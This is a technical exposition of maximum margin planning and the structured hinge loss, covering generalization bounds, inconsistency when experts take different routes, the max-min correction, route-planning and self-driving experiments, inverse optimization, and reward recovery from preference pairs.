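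None of these steps depends on the number of possible outputs, so the bound doesn't either. Every term on its right-hand side is known after training, and the regret theorem limits the average hinge loss. However, a second pass over the same maps would invalidate the first step.

The formula as printed is valid if the hinge stays between 0 and 1. If the hinge can reach B, the square-root term must be multiplied by B. For 100 maps and δ = 0.05, that term is 0.24 with B = 1 and 2.4 with B = 10. A loss that counts cells grows with the length of the path, so the bound can still depend on the size of the output through B unless the designer scales the loss and the costs.

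### When the maps are not independent

The 2003 theorem does not apply directly to paths because it assumes a fixed number of labels that can take any combination of values. A route could be treated as a chain whose labels are cells, but routes differ in length, and each step can only go to a neighbouring cell. The 2007 bound allows any set of outputs, and Ratliff and colleagues mention robot trajectories as an example.

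Both bounds count whole examples, so a path of 600 steps counts as one example, and dependence between its steps does not invalidate them. Dependence between maps can, and it is common in robot data, which often consist of overlapping crops of one satellite image or successive stretches of one drive. For example, if 100 training maps are made by cropping each of 10 sites ten times, the square-root term for 100 maps is 0.24, but the data are closer to 10 independent maps, for which the term would be 0.77. If the crops of a site come one after another, the average hinge is also misleading, because the learner has already adapted to the site when it reaches the later crops.

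The upper bound on the training loss still holds, as does the regret theorem, which applies to any sequence of maps. The first two steps of the 2007 argument also hold in a weaker form. For any sequence, the average hinge is close to the average of the hinge expected on each next map, given the maps before it. This result applies to a robot that keeps learning from corrections as it drives, but it does not show how well the averaged weights will do at a site the robot has never seen.

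### Three experts who disagree

These bounds are useful only if the hinge can be small. If experts take different routes on the same map, no weights give all the routes a hinge of zero. It then matters whether the hinge is consistent, meaning that the weights that minimize the expected hinge on unlimited data also minimize the expected loss. The hinge of a binary support vector machine is consistent.

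The structured hinge does not have it in general. Suppose three routes A, B and C share no cells between the start and the goal, and the loss between any two of them is 1. Each crosses its own kind of ground, so the learner can set their costs a, b and c separately. Experts take A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. Always driving A gives an expected loss of 0.6, while B and C give 0.7, so the learner should make A the cheapest. If the expert takes A, the hinge is

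h_A = max(0, 1 + a − b, 1 + a − c),

and h_B and h_C have the same form. The table also shows the expected hinge for experts who take A 60% of the time and the others 20% each.

| Costs (a, b, c) | h_A, h_B, h_C | Expected hinge at 40/30/30 | Expected hinge at 60/20/20 | Planned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | any of the three |
| (5, 5.5, 5.5) | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | A |
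| (5, 6, 6) | 0, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | A |
| (6, 5, 6) | 2, 0, 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B |

When the demonstrations split 40/30/30, lowering A's cost helps on 40% of them and hurts by the same amount on each of the other 60%. Equal costs are optimal, and they give the planner a three-way tie.

To see that this always happens without a majority, note that h_A is at least 1 + a − b and h_B is at least 1 + b − a. Their sum is therefore at least 2 whatever the costs, and the same holds for the other two pairs. If experts take the routes with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, the expected hinge is

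(½ − p_C)(h_A + h_B) + (½ − p_B)(h_A + h_C) + (½ − p_A)(h_B + h_C).

If no probability exceeds ½, none of the factors in front is negative, so the expected hinge is at least 2 × (3/2 − 1) = 1. Equal costs achieve this minimum, and if all three probabilities are below ½, only equal costs do. More data cannot break the tie, and neither can the penalty on large weights, because it also favours equal costs.

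Liu proved in 2007 that, for the 0-1 loss, the multiclass hinge of Crammer and Singer is consistent only if one class always has probability above one half. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, point out that this condition is much harder to meet when the number of outputs is exponentially large. On a grid with billions of routes, even a careful expert may not take exactly the same path more than half the time.

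### Losses with a route in between

The same disagreement among experts can be harmless under a different loss. Suppose A, B and C are the left, middle and right lanes of a road, and the loss is the number of lanes between the planned route and the expert's. If the experts split 40/30/30, the expected loss is 0.9 for the left lane, 0.7 for the middle and 1.1 for the right. Equal costs give an expected hinge of 1.7, but costs of (6, 5, 6) give 1.4, the lowest possible value. The learner then singles out the middle lane, which has the lowest expected loss even though more experts choose the left.

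Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, explain the difference. They consider symmetric losses that are zero only for identical outputs. For the hinge to be consistent, any three outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ must have an output z that lies between every two of them:

L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂),

and likewise for the other two pairs. The output z may be one of the three, as the middle lane is. For the three separate routes, z would need a loss of ½ to each of them, and no such route exists.

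The condition rules out many common losses, including squared differences and the 0-1 loss with more than two outputs. It even rules out the Hamming loss on words, for which Taskar and colleagues designed the method. For example, "cat", "cot" and "cut" are all one letter apart, and no word lies halfway between them.

For paths, one symmetric loss counts the visited cells off the expert path plus the expert cells missed. The route z must then contain exactly the cells that lie on at least two of the three paths. These cells seldom form a path, and three separate routes have no such cells. The theorem does not cover the visited-cell loss, which is not symmetric in general. But if the three separate routes have the same length, the visited-cell loss is the same between any two of them, so the counterexample applies.

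Nowak-Vila and colleagues also prove that the hinge is consistent whenever the outputs are the nodes of a tree and the loss is the distance between them along the tree. The lanes are the simplest case, a tree without branches. Whether every loss that meets the three-output condition gives a consistent hinge is still an open question.

The hinge is also consistent for some losses that do not come from a tree. If a route consists of independent choices between two options, each with its own adjustable cost, the hinge is a sum of binary hinges and is therefore consistent. This applies to optional side steps around single cells, but not to a junction with three branches that differ equally from one another.

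The hinge is consistent for many more losses when one output has a probability of at least one half. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that this holds for any loss that is a distance, and so obeys the triangle inequality. At exactly one half, equal costs still tie for the minimum in the three-route case, so in practice the probability has to exceed one half. Under these conditions, the lowest expected hinge is exactly twice the lowest expected loss (0.8 and 0.4 at 60/20/20), so the upper bound is off by a factor of two even where minimizing the hinge gives the right route.

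### The max-min correction

The correction that Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi proposed in 2020 changes how the loss enters the objective. Write c(y) for the cost of path y and let p be a probability distribution over paths. The ordinary hinge for an expert path yᵢ is

c(yᵢ) + max over p of [ expected L(yᵢ, y) − expected c(y) ],

where both expectations are over paths y drawn from p. The maximum falls on a single path, so this is the same quantity as before. The max-min version is

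c(yᵢ) + max over p of [ min over z of expected L(z, y) − expected c(y) ].

For each distribution p, the loss now refers to whichever path z does best against p, rather than to the expert's path. On the three separate routes, equal costs now give an objective of 2/3 for every expert. Costs of (5, 6, 6) give 0 if the expert takes A and 1 otherwise, so the expected value at 40/30/30 is 0.6, which is also the expected loss of always taking A. Since 0.6 is lower than 2/3, the learner makes A the lowest-cost path.

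Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the new objective is consistent for every loss they consider. They also prove that if the loss is symmetric and an optimal output always has a probability of at least 1/C, then

excess expected loss ≤ C × excess expected objective,

where "excess" means the amount above the minimum. For three routes with equal losses, C is 3. At equal costs the objective is 0.067 above its minimum, so the expected loss can be at most 0.2 above its own. In fact it is 0.1 above if the planner breaks the tie in favour of B or C. For a loss that adds up over labels, C depends on the worst single label and not on the number of possible outputs.

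With n independent examples and a sufficiently rich family of cost functions, the bound on the max-min method's excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The comparable bound for conditional random fields shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data for the max-min method and sixteen times as much for a conditional random field.

With the max-min correction, the objective is no longer an upper bound on the loss, as Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi note in the slides for their 2020 talk, *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Markov Networks (M4Ns)*. When the routes have equal costs, the objective is 2/3, but a planner that picks the wrong route has a loss of 1. A small max-min value on one map therefore doesn't guarantee a low-loss plan for that map, whereas a small hinge value does.

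It also takes more computation, because each update has to solve a small game between p and z through repeated projections instead of searching once for the worst output. For a sequence, one projection takes about as long as one Viterbi pass, but the experiments used ten rounds per letter with four projections each, or about 320 projections for an eight-letter word. The theory allows on the order of n√n projections in total. In practice, starting each game from its previous solution reduced this to the order of n. A* cannot carry out these projections on a map, nor those of the extragradient method.

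The measured gains were modest. Over 14 random splits of each data set, the max-min method had a lower test error than the ordinary hinge on five of seven classification tasks. The largest improvement was on recognizing single letters, where the error fell from 14.6% to 13.5%. Both methods had an error of 16.2% on the handwritten words of 2003, probably because most letter images have one clearly most probable reading, so the majority condition holds for each letter.

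An inconsistent objective can thus work well on real data. *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction* (2023) proves that another family of losses is inconsistent, although these losses also perform well in practice. It cites the argument that consistency theory often assumes an unrealistically large family of models. The argument also applies to maximum margin planning, where every map shares one short list of weights. The learner may be unable to set the costs of three routes separately, in which case the outcome depends as much on its features as on the objective.

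### Later results

Nowak-Vila and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2022, the restricted max-margin loss. It keeps the ordinary hinge but maximizes only over distributions p for which the expert's path is the best response. The resulting loss is consistent for the 0-1 loss and wherever the ordinary hinge is consistent. It is still inconsistent for squared differences, and nobody had yet found an efficient way to do the restricted maximization for structured outputs.

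More recent work addresses the objection about unrealistic models. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees*, study bounds that account for which models the learner can choose from and that don't assume infinite data. They show that the widely used structured losses have no useful bound of this kind and propose new losses that do. *Linear-Core Surrogates* describes the 2023 guarantees as square-root bounds and derives linear ones for a family of smooth losses. Leaving constants aside, a linear bound means that an objective within 0.01 of its minimum keeps the loss within 0.01 of its own minimum, where a square-root bound allows 0.1. Because the losses are smooth, training can also estimate gradients by random sampling instead of searching for the worst output, which made it 23 times faster than a structured support vector machine on tagging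 with a large vocabulary. But even the simplest of these theorems, for two classes, assumes that the model can produce any score for any input, which a planner with 30 weights for all its maps cannot do.

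## Tests on route planning and later uses of the objective

Experiments are needed to show how well a planner with a few learned weights works on real terrain. Ratliff and colleagues tested one in 2006 on satellite images and laser scans, and a Google study later compared maximum margin planning with other methods on recorded drives. Researchers have also used the objective in self-driving cars and operations research, where the search for the worst violation can be quite different.

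### The tests of 2006

In the first test, Ratliff and colleagues sorted the cells of a satellite image into five colour classes and used the classes as features. They added smoothed versions of these features so that a cell's cost could also depend on nearby cells. They trained the learner on a single path drawn in one part of the image, then used A* to plan with the learned costs in another part. Training on a path along a road produced routes that followed roads, while training on a path that kept under cover produced routes that stayed among the trees. The image and features were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the demonstrated path.

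The second test used a laser scan from a helicopter. The features were averages and standard deviations of elevation, reflectance, hue, saturation and the local shape of the laser returns, again with smoothed versions. In regions held out of training, the planned path often matched the expert's well. Where it differed, it still used roads and avoided buildings and grass.

The loss-augmented paths on these maps generally looked worse than the final ones, which Ratliff and colleagues took as a sign of successful learning. But the ordering holds for any weights, good or bad. Let y₀ be the cheapest path on the learned costs c, and y₁ the cheapest path after the loss has been subtracted. Then

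c(y₁) − L(y₁) ≤ c(y₀) − L(y₀), and therefore L(y₁) − L(y₀) ≥ c(y₁) − c(y₀) ≥ 0.

With an exact planner, the loss-augmented path cannot have a smaller loss than the final path. The evidence that training worked is how close the final path came to the expert's.

### What the comparisons leave open

Ratliff and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives on the laser data. One was a classifier that predicted which neighbouring cell the expert would enter next, using the same local features plus the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its full paths matched the expert's poorly. If errors are independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time makes fewer than six correct moves on average before its first mistake, and has a 4% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Some mistakes do no harm, such as moving to a parallel cell on the same road,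 but others compound as Bagnell described. Ratliff and colleagues say they found it difficult to design good features for the classifier, so a better version might have narrowed the gap.

The other alternative was to learn costs from labels. A trainer marked regions as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned to predict those levels from the features. The trainer had the considerable advantages of knowing how the planner worked, going through several rounds of retraining and inspection, and having already seen the costs that maximum margin planning had found on the same data. The resulting cost maps looked right, but they produced clearly worse paths and a higher loss on held-out maps.

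A cost map can rank every kind of ground correctly and still produce the wrong path. On the three-route graph, weights of (1, 0.5) give a grass cell a cost of 1.5 and an ordinary cell a cost of 1. Grass correctly has the higher cost, but the planner picks the shortcut because its total cost is 5, compared with 6 for the expert path. The regression only reduces errors in the costs of individual cells, while maximum margin planning corrects the costs whenever they lead to the wrong path.

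These results support training through the planner, but they provide little evidence about the loss-scaled margin, because both alternatives differ from maximum margin planning in much more than the margin. To isolate the margin's effect, Ratliff and colleagues would have had to train on the same maps with the loss set to zero, which gives the perceptron, and again with an equal margin for every wrong path. They made that comparison in 2007 for handwritten words, but the 2006 route-planning tests did not include it or a test of feature matching. Most of the results are pictures of individual maps, and the only evidence about the loss is the remark that smoothing it helped somewhat.

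### Maximum margin planning on recorded drives

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports a far larger comparison. Its road network has 200 million states, and its data are de-identified trips that people made over two weeks while using navigation. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, the researchers had 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, split by date. Training every method on the whole network would have taken too much computation, so they compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, with 360,000 validation routes.

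The main metric is accuracy, the share of trips for which the planned route matches the driver's exactly. A second measures how much the two routes overlap. For both, the planner uses the learned costs without the margin.

The study tests each method with several kinds of cost function. The simplest is a weighted sum of road features, such as travel time, surface and speed limit. Another learns a separate correction for every road segment, which can repair errors in the map. In Nottingham, for instance, a usable road had been marked as private because of a gate that is never closed. The table gives the accuracy for driving, in percent.

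| Method | Weighted features | Segment corrections | Neural network | Network and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

The maximum entropy method gives each route a probability proportional to exp(−cost), as a conditional random field does for labellings. The Bayesian method applies a similar rule to each turn, using the cost of the best route that begins with that turn. The receding-horizon method, which the study proposes, combines random choices with ordinary planning.

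The fastest route matched 40.3% of drives, and hand-tuned penalties raised this to 42.7%. Maximum margin planning with weighted features did slightly worse than the hand-tuned costs its training started from. Its overlap with the drivers' routes was also lower, at 0.65 against 0.68. For mopeds and scooters, it beat the hand-tuned costs by 46.9% to 44.8% but was still more than two percentage points behind the other learned methods.

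With 360,000 routes, a difference of three points is far too large to be due to chance. The receding-horizon method's lead of about 0.2 points over the next-best method is less certain, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122 for the two kinds of vehicle. The study reports both leads as significant, although neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

For maximum margin planning, the cost function mattered more than the choice of method. Segment corrections raised its accuracy by six points, to within a point of the best method using the same cost function. Adding a neural network to the corrections then lowered its accuracy but raised that of every other method.

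The researchers say that maximum margin planning lacks robustness to noise in real data. The inconsistency of the hinge may be one reason. Drivers often choose different routes for the same trip, and if no route has a majority, minimizing the hinge can push the routes' costs towards a tie. Even the best method matched only about half of the drives, so many trips may well have no majority route. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, and others are possible. For example, the fixed bias in their settings may have favoured routes with few segments. They also didn't try a margin of zero, so the results don't show whether the margin helped.

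Maximum margin planning has a computational advantage because each update needs only Dijkstra's algorithm, while the maximum entropy method has to add up the probabilities of all routes, including those with loops. If costs are too close to zero, the number of long routes grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the sum becomes infinite. The researchers saw the training loss jump suddenly when costs approached this point. Maximum margin planning avoids the infinite sum, but subtracting the loss can also cause a problem with loops.

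### Horizon zero

The receding-horizon method also connects these algorithms. Its policy chooses turns at random for a horizon of H steps, favouring those that lead to low-cost routes, and then follows the lowest-cost route to the destination. With an unlimited horizon it becomes the maximum entropy method, and with H = 1 it becomes the Bayesian method. With H = 0 it becomes maximum margin planning, provided the margin has already been subtracted from the costs.

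To see why, suppose the driver's route passes through the states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and has visitation counts μᵢ. Let ρ(x) be the visitation counts of the policy when it starts from x. At every state on the route, the method compares two continuations: the driver's next step followed by the policy, and the policy alone. Adding up the comparisons for H = 0 gives

μᵢ + [ρ(x₂) + … + ρ(xₙ)] − [ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂) + … + ρ(xₙ)] = μᵢ − ρ(x₁).

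All the terms cancel except those for the driver's route and the planner's route from the start. Multiplying by the feature matrix gives Fμᵢ − Fμ*, the subgradient of the structured hinge loss. With a longer horizon, the terms no longer cancel, because the policy has one fewer random step left after the driver's step than it has on its own.

This reduction requires the margin, which depends on the driver's route, so each demonstration needs its own loss-augmented cost map. With H = 0 and ordinary costs, the same calculation gives the perceptron's update. In the study, a horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum entropy method. The researchers suggest that people may weigh many routes for the next few turns and plan more roughly beyond them.

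### Driving planners that search among samples

A self-driving car has to plan its speed as well as its path. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to turn ten laser sweeps and a detailed map into a grid of costs for each future time step. A trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs at the positions it occupies at each step. Because all trajectories have the same number of time steps, negative costs cause no problems, as is also the case when reading words of a fixed length.

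The car's limits on steering and acceleration make it NP-hard to find the lowest-cost drivable trajectory, so the planner samples many trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. Half of the samples are straight lines, a quarter are circular arcs, and a quarter are clothoids, which are curves whose curvature changes steadily. The sampler combines each shape with a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 metres per second squared.

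Nobody can supply the correct cost of every place on the road, so Zeng and colleagues train the costs with a max-margin loss that compares the human trajectory with sampled alternatives. They add a second objective for detecting other vehicles and predicting their movements, because a human trajectory covers only a small part of the grid and learning from it alone was slow.

*QuAD* (2024), a later driving planner, uses a margin with two parts. One is the distance between the waypoints of a candidate and those of the human trajectory. The other is a safety margin for any candidate that collides with a recorded object. Suppose the human trajectory costs 10 and a collision adds 10 to the required margin:

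- A candidate 1 metre away costs 10.5, so it misses its margin by 0.5.
- A candidate 4 metres away costs 15 and has more than its full margin.
- A candidate 2 metres away hits a parked car and costs 13. It needs a margin of 12 but has only 3, so it misses by 9.

Training then concentrates on the collision, even though the planner already ranks the human trajectory above all three. The distance term is just as necessary, because some trajectories pass within centimetres of the human's, and a fixed margin would require the costs to separate them from it as sharply as a swerve off the road. *QuAD* first trains a network to predict which places will be occupied, then freezes it and adjusts only the weights that combine the different costs. This brings the learning problem closer to that of 2006.

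Searching among sampled trajectories also allows losses that don't decompose into a sum over time steps, because the program can compute the loss of each complete trajectory and compare the results directly. For example, the loss can include a safety margin that applies once, however many objects a trajectory hits. Slack rescaling would be equally easy.

However, the sampled hinge loss can be smaller than the hinge loss over all drivable trajectories. If one in a thousand trajectories from the sampler is a serious violation, 100 random samples miss all such violations about 90% of the time, and 1,000 samples miss them 37% of the time. An approximate A* search limits how much its path's cost can exceed the minimum, whereas a random sample gives no such limit. The hinge remains an upper bound on the loss of the planned trajectory if the planner chooses from the same list that training used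 and the list includes the human trajectory, but this is not guaranteed when the planner draws a new sample on the road.

*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) drops the margin. Its planner chooses among K fixed template trajectories and learns costs that maximize the probability of the expert's choice. Under this objective, a template just beside the expert's and one that runs into a wall are equally wrong. The planner uses only camera images, so comparing it with planners that use lidar cannot isolate the effect of removing the margin.

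### The same loss from a geometric argument

In inverse optimization, the route to this objective started from geometry. Chan and colleagues distinguish classical methods, which require the observed decisions to be exactly optimal, from data-driven methods, which penalize departures from optimality. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose a penalty of the second kind, the augmented suboptimality loss:

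ℓ(w) = max over x of [w · φ(x̂) − w · φ(x) + d(x̂, x)].

Here x̂ is the expert's decision, x is any allowed decision, φ gives a decision's features, and d measures the distance between the two decisions. If the decisions are paths and d is the loss L, this is the structured hinge loss. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues note that their training problem is equivalent to maximum margin planning when d is the Hamming distance, the penalty on the weights is the Euclidean norm, and the features are linear in the decision.

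They started from the set of all weights that explain the data, which is a cone because multiplying the weights by a positive number doesn't change the best decision. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, had shown that the circumcenter is the safest choice if the expert's true weights could be anywhere in the cone. The circumcenter is the direction whose largest angle to any other member of the cone is as small as possible. Let α be that largest angle. If α is at most 90 degrees, the true weights have length 1, and the features of any two decisions differ by at most 1, then the decision planned with the circumcenter is at most sin α worse than the best decision under the true weights.

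Computing the circumcenter is intractable in general, and it is undefined when no weights explain all the data. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore propose the incenter, the direction farthest from the boundary of the cone. They find it by solving

minimize ‖w‖ subject to w · φ(x) − w · φ(x̂) ≥ ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖ for every allowed x.

This is margin rescaling with the distance between the feature totals as the loss. Adding slack variables gives the training problem for inconsistent data.

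On the three-route graph, the consistent weights fill the 45-degree wedge w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0. The shortcut's features differ from the expert's by (−2, 2) and the detour's by (2, 0), so the required margins are 2.83 and 2. The solution is (1, 2.41), exactly halfway between the edges of the wedge. With only two weights, the circumcenter points in the same direction, and α is 22.5 degrees.

The incenter offers a reason for choosing one loss over another, but it depends on the units of the features. If the designer records each grass cell as 10 instead of 1, the extra cost of grass rises from 2.4 times the cost of a step to 11 times. The visited-cell loss without slack gives a ratio of 1.5 in either case. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues argue that the incenter is the choice most robust to disturbances in the data, but this robustness is relative to the scale chosen for each feature.

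They also found that the incenter could outperform the circumcenter in simulations. The learner received 100 decisions, each consisting of six yes-or-no choices. All the decisions in a run came from the same hidden weights, so these tests did not include experts who disagree.

### Removing or approximating the distance term

Setting d to zero gives the suboptimality loss, which is the perceptron's objective. Zero weights minimize this loss, so adding the usual penalty on large weights always produces zero weights. A fair test of the distance term so needs another way to fix the scale, such as requiring the weights to have length 1. With that constraint, every direction in the wedge on the three-route graph would be equally good, including the wedge's edge, where the shortcut ties with the expert path.

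The search for the worst decision maximizes d(x̂, x) − w · φ(x). The distance between feature totals is not decomposable, so an ordinary planner cannot do this search directly. For decisions with continuous parts, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use the largest difference in any one coordinate and check each coordinate in both directions. The same method would work for paths if the loss were the largest difference in any one feature total. With 30 features, the program would run the planner 60 times, each time raising or lowering one weight by 1, and keep the worst result. A cheapest path would still have to exist under the changed costs.

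Their training algorithm picks one example at random and uses an approximate solution to the search. As with an approximate planner, the average error of the searches adds to the bound on the training objective. The rest of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates. A learner can therefore start with quick, rough searches and make them more accurate as training continues.

The algorithm can multiply the weights instead of adding to them. On the three-route graph with weights (1, 1.5), suppose the search returns the detour and the step size is 0.1. The update multiplies w₁ by e^0.2, which gives 1.22, and leaves w₂ unchanged. Positive weights stay positive under such updates, so if the features are nonnegative, the learner needs no projection to keep ordinary costs positive. It may still need a safeguard against negative loss-augmented costs.

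### A margin that does not grow with the loss

A margin in a recent training objective doesn't necessarily make it a descendant of maximum margin planning. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to recover the reward that a language model has absorbed during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a procedure that trains models to produce outputs people prefer. Their data are pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other. If Δ is the reward of the preferred output minus that of the other, the penalty for the pair is

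max(0, M − Δ).

The margin M is the same for every pair, whether the worse output is slightly rude or a violent threat. Patel and colleagues use a larger fixed margin for "failures", pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, or whose outputs it misclassifies according to known labels. This margin depends on the current reward's errors and near ties, whereas a loss-scaled margin would depend on how bad the worse output is, measured for example by its toxicity. The method also uses no planner and does not search for a worst alternative, since each pair already contains the only alternative considered.

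Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, and present this as a way to reduce ambiguity. The margin alone reduces ambiguity less than this suggests, because multiplying a reward that already ranks a pair correctly by a large enough number gives the pair any required margin. Likewise, on the three-route graph, every ratio of w₂ to w₁ above 1 can satisfy the margins of 2 and 4 if the weights are large enough. Maximum margin planning selects among these ratios only through its penalty on large weights.
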